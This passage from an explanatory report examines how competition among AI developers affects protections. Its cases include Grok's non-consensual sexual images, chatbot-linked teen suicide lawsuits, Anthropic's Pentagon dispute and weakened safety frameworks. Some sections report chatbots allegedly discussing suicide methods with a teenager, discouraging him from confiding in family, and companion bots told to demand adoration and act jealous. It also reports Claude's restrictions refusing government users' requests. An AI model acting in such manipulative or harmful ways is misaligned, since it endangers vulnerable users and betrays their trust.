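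- In Canada, the privacy commissioner found that X and xAI had broken the law by using people's images without valid consent. The companies replied that users were responsible for what they made. The commissioner asked them to suspend the tool until it was safe, and they refused. "I can't force them to do it," he said, according to Narcity's *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law*.
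- In Britain, the media regulator Ofcom had reached the stage of deciding whether X broke the law, as The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reported in October. Jess Asato, a member of parliament, has separately asked the High Court to make xAI build permanent safeguards, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*.
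- In the European Union, an inquiry that began in January was still open. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, notes that X had filed three annual reports on the risks of its service, as EU law requires, without mentioning Grok in any of them.
- In the United States, the two state suits were unresolved. Popular AI (2026), in *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*, gives the maximum penalty for each wilful violation as $2,500 in Virginia and $25,000 in Oregon.

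Meanwhile, Grok gained users. Its daily downloads in the first 19 days of January were 72 percent higher than in the same part of December, and it entered Apple's top ten. Some new users may have come for other features or out of curiosity, but the scandal clearly didn't drive customers away. The legal costs also look small so far. Before its share sale, SpaceX put the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). That is about 0.03 percent of the company's market value in November.

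Public anger had more effect than the law, at least at first. In January xAI limited image generation on X to paying users, then announced a block on images of real people in revealing clothes wherever such images are illegal. In AI Forensics' samples, the share of Grok's images that showed people in minimal clothing fell from over half to about 10 percent by mid-January. xAI says it acted promptly against "bad actors" who got around its safeguards. But in June *WIRED* found dozens of sexual deepfakes on Grok's website.

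### Adam Raine and the launch of GPT-4o

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in a California court in August 2025 over the death of their son Adam, who had killed himself that April at age 16. They allege that ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, discussed methods of suicide with him, discouraged him from confiding in his family and offered to help him write a suicide note.

OpenAI presented GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, one day before Google's annual developer conference. The Raines allege in their complaint that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, moved the launch forward to get ahead of Google, which left one week for safety testing that was planned to take months. *The Washington Post* had reported in July 2024, before the lawsuit, that OpenAI employees felt pressure to finish the tests in a week to meet the launch date. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch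 had been stressful for its staff.

The link between the rush and the death is weaker. The tests that the newspaper described as hurried were for catastrophic risks, such as help with weapons. More weeks of that testing might not have shown how the model would behave over months of conversation with a distressed teenager. Other protections are more relevant to the case, such as ending conversations about suicide methods or alerting a parent. In October 2025 the Raines added a claim that OpenAI had relaxed its rules for conversations about self-harm to keep people using the product. If that is right, the cause was competition for users' time, which would have had this effect even without a Google event.

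OpenAI denied responsibility in its formal answer that November. It said that Adam had thought about suicide before he used ChatGPT, that he had broken its terms of use, and that the chatbot had told him to seek help more than 100 times. Both sides accept that he talked to ChatGPT about suicide, but they dispute whether the product caused his death and whether a more careful company would have prevented it.

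Other families have made claims similar to the Raines'. Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal group, announced three more suits against OpenAI in October, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. The number of suits is not evidence either way about whether OpenAI hurried because of Google.

### Companion chatbots and children

A companion chatbot plays a friend, a romantic partner or a fictional character. Its maker earns more when people stay longer, and a chatbot that flatters users or acts hurt when they leave can keep them talking. Siddiqui and colleagues obtained the instructions for Ani, a flirtatious cartoon companion that xAI released in mid-2025. The instructions told Ani to expect the user's "UNDIVIDED ADORATION" and to be extremely jealous. Those for xAI's other companions said to ask a fun question if the conversation stalled. The instructions leave little doubt that xAI wanted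 to hold people's attention, though they do not mention competitors.

Character.AI is the best-known case involving children. Two engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded the company after leaving Google, which had declined to release a chatbot they built there. Shazeer later said that large companies saw too much risk to their brands to launch anything fun. As a newcomer with little to lose, Character.AI released its own chatbot.

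Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself. She alleged that he had formed an intense and sexualised attachment to a Character.AI chatbot. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims go forward and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The companies agreed in January 2026 to settle her case and several others, so no court has decided whether the chatbot caused Sewell's death.

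Character.AI could have protected children effectively by keeping them out of open-ended conversations earlier. It announced in October 2025 that it would do so, after a year of lawsuits and public criticism, even though this meant losing some of its most devoted users.

There is more direct evidence that rivals influenced such decisions at Meta. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in April 2025 that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had pushed staff to loosen the limits on its chatbots. Unnamed employees said he had told staff that he had missed out on Snapchat and TikTok and would not miss out again. Meta denied that he had resisted safeguards. In August 2025 the company confirmed that its internal rules had allowed chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children, and said it had removed the passage. Harm to any particular child remains unproven.

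### Posts and photographs as training data

Developers train their models on large amounts of text and images, much of it about people who never agreed to this use. In 2024 Meta planned to train its models on the public Facebook and Instagram posts of European adults, letting them object but not asking for their consent. Meta paused the plan that June after Ireland's data protection regulator, which supervises the company for the EU, asked it to wait.

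Meta called the delay a step backwards for European innovation and competition in AI, and said it was following Google and OpenAI, which had already trained on Europeans' data. The company was giving its rivals' conduct as a reason for not offering a stronger protection, though it may have made the comparison simply because regulators would find it hard to answer.

Meta announced in April 2025 that it would resume training AI on users' public posts. A German consumer organisation asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to stop it, and the court refused on May 23. It held that Meta had a legitimate interest in training AI and could not achieve the same result by less intrusive means. The judges gave weight to the posts already being public and to users' ability to object. The ruling came in urgent proceedings, after a preliminary review of the law, but the court found no violation in what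 is the best-documented case of a rival's example influencing a company.

Asking for consent was possible but would probably have produced much less data. A person who appears in a friend's public post may never find out that a model was trained on it. The Grok images show how losing control over one's photographs can lead to much graver harm. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Faces Probe by Canada Over Sexualized Deepfakes* (2026) reports that Canada's privacy commissioner began investigating X over AI training in February 2025 and widened the investigation to the images a year later.

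### The people who label the data

Contract workers rate chatbots' answers, label pictures and sort violent or sexual material to train AI models. Some workers in Kenya were harmed by work meant to protect users: they read descriptions of abuse so that OpenAI could build a filter to keep such material out of ChatGPT. *Time* reported in 2023 that they took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour, while OpenAI's contract paid their employer, the outsourcing company Sama, $12.50 an hour.

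Pay in the United States is much higher, but some of the complaints are similar. *The Guardian* reported in September 2025 that people rating Google's AI for the contractor GlobalLogic started at $16 an hour, or $21 for those with specialist knowledge. Workers said the time allowed per task had fallen from 30 minutes to 15, although they still had to read and check long answers.

At xAI, managers asked staff to sign a waiver accepting that they would work with sexual and violent content that might traumatise them. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI under fire as Grok chatbot flagged for NSFW* describes workers who had to transcribe users' conversations with Grok, many of them explicit. One worker compared this to eavesdropping, because the users did not know that anyone might be listening.

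The shorter deadlines seem to result from hurry, and xAI loosened its rules on explicit work while it was trying to attract users. Low pay has other causes, namely that the work can move to poorer countries and that workers have little bargaining power. Employers could offer counselling, longer deadlines and the right to refuse disturbing tasks. These measures would cost little compared with what developers spend on computing.

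Competition between developers can also raise pay when skills are scarce. Mercor, which recruits professionals such as doctors and lawyers to train AI, said in October 2025 that its contractors earned more than $85 an hour on average. A developer with no rivals would have less reason to pay that much. It could also push down other workers' wages, since they would have no other buyer for their work.

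### Measuring the whole industry

Lawsuits and leaks tend to expose the worst cases, so they can't show how common such decisions are. There is little systematic evidence. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, published by a Stanford-led group of researchers, scores developers on 100 questions about what they disclose, including about training data, testing and the effects of their models. In December 2025 the 13 companies it covered averaged about 41 points, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney, an image company, each scored 14.

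The researchers made the questions harder and changed which companies they scored, so competition may not explain the fall in the average score. The differences between companies are more informative, because all of them face competition, yet some disclose nearly everything on the list and others almost nothing. IBM sells mainly to businesses that ask for such information, whereas xAI and Midjourney sell largely to consumers who don't. The index measures only disclosure, so a company with bad practices can still score well.

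Companies' own risk reports are not reliable on their own. According to Vergnolle, X reported that it had the risk of child sexual abuse material under control and rated its spread on the platform as "low risk". The assessment left out the chatbot, and a survey that counted such reports would not have revealed that omission.

### Pressure in the other direction

Publicity and lawsuits have repeatedly led companies to add protections. OpenAI introduced parental controls the month after the Raines sued. xAI advertised for more safety staff after the January scandal. X changed its systems after Ofcom found that users who had not verified their age could still reach pornography. Competition did not prevent any of these changes, but all of them came after people had complained of harm.

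There are fewer examples of competition itself producing a protection. The best one is in the business market, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all promise not to train on business customers' data by default. Without that promise, a bank or law firm would refuse to buy, and it can choose another supplier. Consumers get weaker terms. Anthropic used to train on their conversations only if they agreed, but in August 2025 it announced that it would do so unless they opted out.

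Competition therefore seems to protect people who pay, understand the risk and can leave. Companies were not competing for the women whose photographs Grok altered as customers. David Evan Harris, who used to work on responsible AI at Meta, told Siddiqui and colleagues that companies were loosening limits on realistic images of real people as they tried to show that they were gaining users.

Some of this harm would have happened even without competition. A monopolist that earned money from users' time would still want to offer a companion chatbot that held their attention and to train on their posts. Meta has its store of posts because so many people already use its networks. A monopolist would have less reason to rush or to shock people into noticing its product, but its users and workers would have no competitor to switch to.

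## Government customers: surveillance and weapons

A government agency that buys AI has money, knows what it wants and can switch suppliers, so developers try hard to please it. The people it watches or targets have no say in the sale. If a developer refuses to allow a particular use on human rights grounds, the agency can turn to a rival, in which case the developer loses the contract and its refusal may protect no one.

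### When a refusal protects people

A government that wants a surveillance system needs only one company to agree to supply it. Suppose four companies could, and each has an 80 percent chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that all four refuse is 41 percent. With ten companies, it is 11 percent. A manager who realizes this may see no point in refusing, which makes it even more likely that some company will agree.

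Something like this may have happened with Microsoft. *The Guardian* reported in August 2025 that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing recordings of a huge number of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft cut off some of the unit's services the next month. The newspaper's unnamed sources said the unit planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud.

A refusal is more likely to work in four situations:

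- Few companies can do the job. The buyer then has to accept their terms, do without, or force one of them to supply it.
- Switching is slow. Even if a rival takes over in the end, courts, legislators and the press have time to act.
- Staff at several companies object. A company that accepts the work may then lose engineers it can't easily replace.
- The law forbids the use, so a rival can't lawfully take the work either.

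### Anthropic's two limits

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest account of Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the department gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for this work allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but "prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". Lethal autonomous warfare uses weapons that attack without a human choosing the target.

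In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept these two. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, American agencies can buy records of people's movements from data brokers without a warrant. A model could combine such records into detailed profiles of millions of people, perhaps without anyone breaking the law.

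The Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The dispute was therefore about who sets the limits. There is no evidence that the department has used any company's model for either purpose.

On February 24, 2026, Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, met Amodei. According to Anthropic, whose account the government did not dispute in court, Hegseth called the company's concerns understandable but said the department "had many other vendors to choose from that have never raised" them. Few documents in this field show competitive pressure on a protection so directly.

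Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. He said that if it didn't, he would either designate it a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers who might sabotage or subvert military systems, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. The threats were hard to reconcile, since one treated Anthropic as a danger and the other treated it as indispensable. They also show that a company with few rivals can't count on being able to refuse, because a government that depends on it has more reason to compel it.

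Amodei refused on February 26. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation. Hegseth also declared that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. In early March the department formally designated Anthropic under two laws.

Losing the contract alone would have cost Anthropic little. Spread over two years, the contract's $200 million is about 0.15 percent of the company's revenue at its third-quarter rate. But Anthropic estimated that the wider measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company to express concern, and one partner switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

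### OpenAI's agreement and the employees' response

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of Hegseth's order. It listed three uses it would not allow: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. OpenAI says the contract permits all lawful purposes but ties these limits to existing law and department policy, and holds the department to the current versions even if the rules later change. After criticism, OpenAI added wording in March against deliberate surveillance of Americans. Sam Altman said the company had been trying to calm the dispute but should not have rushed the announcement.

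It is hard to tell whether OpenAI's terms protect people less than Anthropic's would have. Anthropic wanted limits that went beyond the law. Department policy does not ban autonomous weapons, but it requires appropriate human judgment over the use of force. But OpenAI said it would keep its model in the cloud, run its own safeguards and have cleared staff involved. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its two limits and could not see what the department asked Claude to do. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater", but OpenAI was a competitor and had just taken Anthropic's customer.

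Before the deadline, hundreds of Google employees and dozens at OpenAI had signed an open letter about this replacement problem. They wrote that the Pentagon was trying to divide the companies by making each fear that the others would give in, and that this would work only if no company knew what the others would do. They asked their leaders to refuse the same two uses that Anthropic had refused. Such a letter could help in an assurance game, where each company prefers to refuse if it expects the others to refuse. It would help much less in a prisoner's dilemma, where each company does better by giving in whatever the others do.

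The letter didn't stop OpenAI's agreement, though it may have added to the pressure for limits. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned in protest in March. According to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, employees of OpenAI and Google also filed briefs supporting Anthropic. In the California case, 38 people from major AI companies warned that the government's measures would discourage experts from speaking openly about how AI could go wrong.

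Staff protests have sometimes changed companies' decisions about government contracts, but not always. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google did not renew its contract. The Pentagon continued the project with other contractors. In 2024 Google dismissed about 50 employees after sit-ins against a cloud contract with Israel.

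### What the courts decided

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9, because the department had used two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures later that month and ruled for Anthropic on August 27. Under the law in her case, a supply chain risk is the danger that an adversary may sabotage or otherwise subvert a military system. Lin found that Anthropic did not meet this definition and that the government had punished it for publicly criticising the department.

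The government's behaviour was some of the strongest evidence for her view. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Emil Michael, the official negotiating with Anthropic, wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. By April officials were discussing how to use Mythos, a new Anthropic model, for cybersecurity. The department had also dropped its main technical argument, that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation.

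On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that the 2018 law behind it covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function, and that the majority read "any person" to include a well-intentioned company. Anthropic couldn't switch off a deployed model, but the department would need new versions, which Anthropic shaped through training.

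The majority also accepted practical concerns that Lin had discounted. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. There had also been a dispute about whether Anthropic's contract allowed the use of Claude in an overseas military operation. Lin had noted that one set of refusals, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, involved the ordinary commercial model, and that Amodei had told the department he had no objection to the operation.

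On free speech, Lin saw the government's actions as retaliation for public criticism, while the D.C. Circuit majority saw them as the exclusion of a company that would not accept an essential contract term. If the majority's view prevails, a company that holds to a limit is at risk even if it keeps quiet. In her dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

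Neither case was over by late 2026. The designation under the 2018 law remained in force, and on October 13 Anthropic had asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, since it had reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal against Lin's decision.

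### Did the refusal achieve anything?

In March the department gave its offices up to 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. According to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026), three months later it was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for its classified systems. Security approval is one obstacle for any new supplier, and Anthropic's clearance for top-secret work had taken 18 months. But because the department had several capable companies to choose from, Anthropic could delay its replacement but not prevent it.

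Anthropic lost less business than it feared, at least through September. Claude became the top free app in Apple's US App Store the weekend after the deadline, apparently helped by people who approved of the refusal. The company's revenue also kept growing through the third quarter. However, Lin's temporary order had blocked the broadest measures since March, so the growth is weaker evidence of limited harm than it appears, and Lin gave it little weight for that reason.

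The refusal made two obscure contract terms a national issue, and OpenAI might not have announced its own limits without that attention. But trade associations told the California court that their members feared similar treatment. A manager deciding whether to refuse a government request now has to consider a penalty far larger than the contract, so a company is less likely to refuse alone next time.

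### Google's pledge and other companies' policies

After the Maven protests, Google published AI principles in which it promised not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. It removed both promises on February 4, 2025. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior executive, explained that there was a global competition over AI and that democracies should lead. They wanted companies and governments that shared democratic values to work together on AI that supported national security. Google still promised to follow widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, but that standard leaves much more to its own judgment than a ban does.

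The rivalry in this explanation is mainly between countries. A commercial motive is plausible too, since Google's competitors were already moving into defence:

- OpenAI removed a general ban on military use from its policies in January 2024. It kept a ban on using its products to develop weapons or harm people, and by December it was working with the defence company Anduril on protection against drones.
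- Meta opened its Llama models to American defence agencies and their contractors in November 2024. Until then its terms had forbidden military use.
- Anthropic formed a partnership with the defence software company Palantir the same month, and later gave up most of its remaining restrictions in its talks with the Pentagon.

In July 2025 the Pentagon announced agreements of up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Within 18 months, four leading developers had loosened their policies in the same direction. This is consistent with a race to the bottom, but also with four companies responding separately to the war in Ukraine, fear of China and a new administration. No disclosed internal document shows that one of them changed its policy because another had. Hegseth's remark about other vendors is better evidence of a race, though it concerns the Pentagon's tactics rather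 than the companies' motives.

### Who should set the limits

Many people think that elected governments, not their suppliers, should decide how a country defends itself. The D.C. Circuit majority wrote that the president and Hegseth must balance the competing risks. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that the armed forces face too much uncertainty if a supplier they depend on keeps control over lawful uses. This argument is most persuasive for decisions made during an operation. Michael claimed that Anthropic had wanted the department to call for permission before making an exception to the limits, which would work badly during a missile attack. Amodei himself accepts that military decisions belong to the government.

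But a government can make its own decisions without being able to require every company to help. An agency that dislikes a product can simply not buy it, as Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals judges (Bloomberg, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026). The argument from elections is also weaker for domestic surveillance than for weapons, because a government that can watch its critics closely may find it easier to stay in power.

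Under the UN Guiding Principles, a company's responsibility for human rights goes beyond obeying national law, so it can't assume that every lawful use is acceptable. A developer also knows better than its customers how often its model makes mistakes, so Anthropic's warning about weapons deserves some weight. But the limits companies set for themselves can be poor ones. Anthropic's limit on mass surveillance, for example, covered only Americans, although people elsewhere have the same right to privacy.

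If all four companies in the earlier example agreed on common limits, the buyer would have no other supplier to turn to. The main objection is that four companies with no democratic mandate could then deny an elected government something that its laws allow. Their agreement might also count as a group boycott under antitrust law. Each company could instead publish its own limits, which would carry less legal risk and give rivals some of the same reassurance, but it could abandon those limits as easily as Google did. A statute forbidding a use would bind every domestic supplier and leave the choice with elected representatives. It would not bind suppliers or armies abroad, which is one reason for the international talks on autonomous weapons.

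## Safety testing and safety promises under competitive pressure

Cuts to safety testing are harder for the public to see than a chatbot losing a protection or a dispute over a military contract, because the testing takes place inside the company and the disasters it is meant to prevent have not happened. Most of the evidence comes from testers who talk to journalists and from changes in the companies' written promises.

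### Less time for testing

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. According to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), eight people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that staff and outside groups now had less time and fewer resources for the tests. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that GPT-4's testers had six months in 2023 and that one current tester called the new pace "reckless". Someone who had tested GPT-4 told the *Financial Times* that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. A test lasting a few days would probably have missed them.

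OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing faster. According to The Decoder, the safety framework it published a few days later combines automated tests with in-depth reviews so that testing can keep up with frequent updates.

Automation can do some of this work well. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method that would find as many ways around its chemical and biological weapons filters as everyone in its bug bounty combined (a bug bounty pays outsiders to find flaws). It met the goal with an automated system in October, almost three months early, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). But the company judged the result itself, and looking for new ways past a known filter is easier to automate than looking for a danger nobody has thought of.

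System cards, the safety documents that developers publish with new models, don't establish how long testers get with a model. OpenAI reported that outside partners and others spent 5,000 hours testing GPT-5 before its release in August 2025, but a hundred people could put in that many hours in less than two weeks.

Outside testers' access is a little easier to judge. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, wrote in April 2025 that it had examined OpenAI's o3 in a relatively short time. Since then OpenAI has worked with a wider range of outside testers, which helped it rank first for risk assessment in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. More outsiders can now examine models, but each doesn't necessarily have more time to do so.

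According to press accounts, the tests became shorter because OpenAI was racing Google, Meta and xAI. The testers are more reliable sources on how much time they had than on the reason for it. But competition could plausibly have shortened the tests even if nobody ordered a cut. A company that releases a major model every few months because its competitors do can't spend six months testing each one after training ends.

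### Models that came out before their safety documents

Three releases in 2025 drew complaints that the paperwork was late or missing:

- Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published its first safety document about three weeks later. It called the first version experimental and said that it had already tested it. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused the company of breaking a promise it had made at an international AI summit in Seoul.
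- OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, on the grounds that the model was not at the frontier.
- xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its model card in August.

When a company publishes a safety document late, outsiders can't check its work until many people are already using the model, though the tests themselves may have been done on time. By calling a model "experimental", a company in a hurry can launch when its rivals do and explain itself afterwards. OpenAI's reason for GPT-4.1 was different, and it was fair if the model added no new danger. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model, so a delay like Google's now carries a legal risk.

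### OpenAI's clause about its rivals

OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework of April 2025, sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels. A model with "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability needs them while it is still in development. An internal group advises on whether the safeguards are good enough, and OpenAI's management decides.

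The company may adjust these requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* attaches four conditions. The company must:

1. confirm rigorously that the risks have actually changed;
2. acknowledge publicly that it is making an adjustment;
3. assess that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
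4. keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

Fortune (2025) cited critics of the clause, including Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. The conditions make the clause narrower than a general permission to copy a careless rival, and the second means outsiders would know the first time OpenAI used it. But OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met them. The third condition is also easier to meet than it looks, because once one dangerous model is on the market, a second adds less risk than the first did. The worse the rival's behaviour, the easier it is to argue that copying it does little harm.

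OpenAI made other changes in the same revision with no obvious connection to competitors. It stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk and dropped the two lowest risk levels. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critical commentary, objects more to the loss of a category for unknown dangers, because OpenAI would now have to identify such a danger before planning for it. In 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, but the company still treats the Preparedness Framework as the basis of its own approach.

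### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic went further than its competitors in 2023. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy tied each level of capability to a set of safeguards. If the safeguards fell behind, the policy would require the company "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still opened with a commitment not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

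Anthropic had already loosened some details of its safety policy by then. The changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records that in October 2024 the company doubled the longest interval between full rounds of testing, from three months to six. In May 2025 it removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that its security had to withstand. Anthropic gave technical reasons for both changes, and neither explanation mentions competitors. It said, for example, that the three-month schedule had led its teams to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones.

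Anthropic cited competition when it rewrote its safety policy in February 2026 and dropped the commitment to pause development. It argued that if one developer stopped while others continued with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for. An executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

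This is the best documentary evidence that rivalry has weakened a promise about catastrophic risk, because the company itself gave rivalry as the reason. The evidence is unusual because Anthropic was responding to what it expected its competitors to do. A company may also prefer blaming its rivals to admitting that a pause would cost it too much money, though the two reasons overlap, since a pause costs most when customers can go elsewhere.

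People who follow Anthropic disagree about how serious the change was. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many of them think the company broke its word, and that some now give no weight to any developer's safety commitments. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay defending the revision, recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. The essay argues that people should judge each change on its merits, because companies that fear punishment for every revision will promise less. That argument is reasonable for testing schedules but works less well for a promise to stop, which is only useful if the company keeps it when stopping has become expensive.

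Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect in July 2026 and was still current in December. Some of its requirements apply regardless of what competitors do. Anthropic must maintain or strengthen its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and set public safety goals, which it describes as targets rather than hard commitments. If it wants to go ahead with a dangerous model mainly because other companies' models already pose similar risks, its board and trust must approve the risk report.

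The promises to delay a model depend on competitors. They concern "highly capable" models, meaning roughly those that could replace Anthropic's whole research staff or double the pace of AI progress, and they apply in two situations:

- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It must then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
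- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. It must then delay until its own precautions are as good as theirs.

Anthropic's promise to pause covers a race that it is winning easily and a race in which everyone is careful. It does not cover a close race with one careless competitor, where a company has most reason to cut corners on safety. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but it has not promised to.

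On November 10, 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company based this on the models it expected to build. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic would struggle to show that no competitor will soon catch up. It would also struggle to show that all its competitors are careful. Crossing the threshold therefore probably doesn't oblige the company to delay anything.

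OpenAI's clause keeps its requirements in place until it can confirm that a competitor has released something dangerous, whereas Anthropic's promises require it to delay only once it has good evidence about its competitors. Since developers hide much of their work, a company may not know what its rivals are doing, which makes OpenAI's default safer, at least on paper.

### Google DeepMind, and how one change can lead to others

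Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" for dangers such as cyberattacks and help with weapons. Under the September 2025 edition, a model that reaches one of these levels needs a review of the case for its safety before release. Google describes some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they do little good if only one company adopts them. It also says that its own adoption of the framework may depend on whether others adopt something similar. This is the vaguest of the three companies' conditions because Google names no event that would trigger a change, whereas OpenAI has to announce an adjustment and Anthropic has to describe its competitors' safeguards in its risk report.

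| Framework | Main requirement | Effect of rivals' conduct | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (April 2025) | Safeguards before release, or during development for the most dangerous models | It may adjust its requirements, on four conditions | Management, with advice from an internal group |
| Anthropic (July 2026) | Regular risk reports and continued weapons safeguards | It must delay only if it is clearly ahead or all its rivals are careful | Chief executive and a safety officer, sometimes with the board and trust |
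| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | A safety review once a model reaches a critical level | Its adoption of the framework may depend on others | Unclear who could stop a release against executives' wishes |

Suppose a fourth company releases a model that can do most AI research by itself, and protects it badly against theft. OpenAI can relax its security, as long as it stays better than the fourth company's. Anthropic can no longer say that all its competitors are careful, so its promise to match them lapses. Google can point out that the industry has no common standard. Each company's response gives the other two another reason to relax their security, and all three can end up close to the least careful developer's level without breaking a promise.

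Conditions can also lead a company to take more precautions. If a competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard at a cost that Anthropic could match, Anthropic must make a significant effort to do the same, though it need not delay a model to do so. A conditional promise is a sensible strategy in an assurance game, provided that the companies can see one another's precautions and at least one of them starts by being careful.

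### What the AI Safety Index measures

The Future of Life Institute graded nine companies in July 2026. Its staff collected evidence up to June 3 from public documents and a survey of the companies, covering 37 indicators in six areas. Seven experts then graded each company in each area against an absolute standard, choosing their own weights, and the institute averaged the results. It used the American scale, from 4 points for an A to 0 for an F. The table shows the overall grades and those in the two areas most closely related to catastrophic risk. "Existential safety" covers a company's plans for controlling AI that could threaten humanity.

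| Company | Overall | Score | Previous grade (December 2025) | Safety framework | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D | F | F |
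| Mistral | F | 0.33 | – | F | F |

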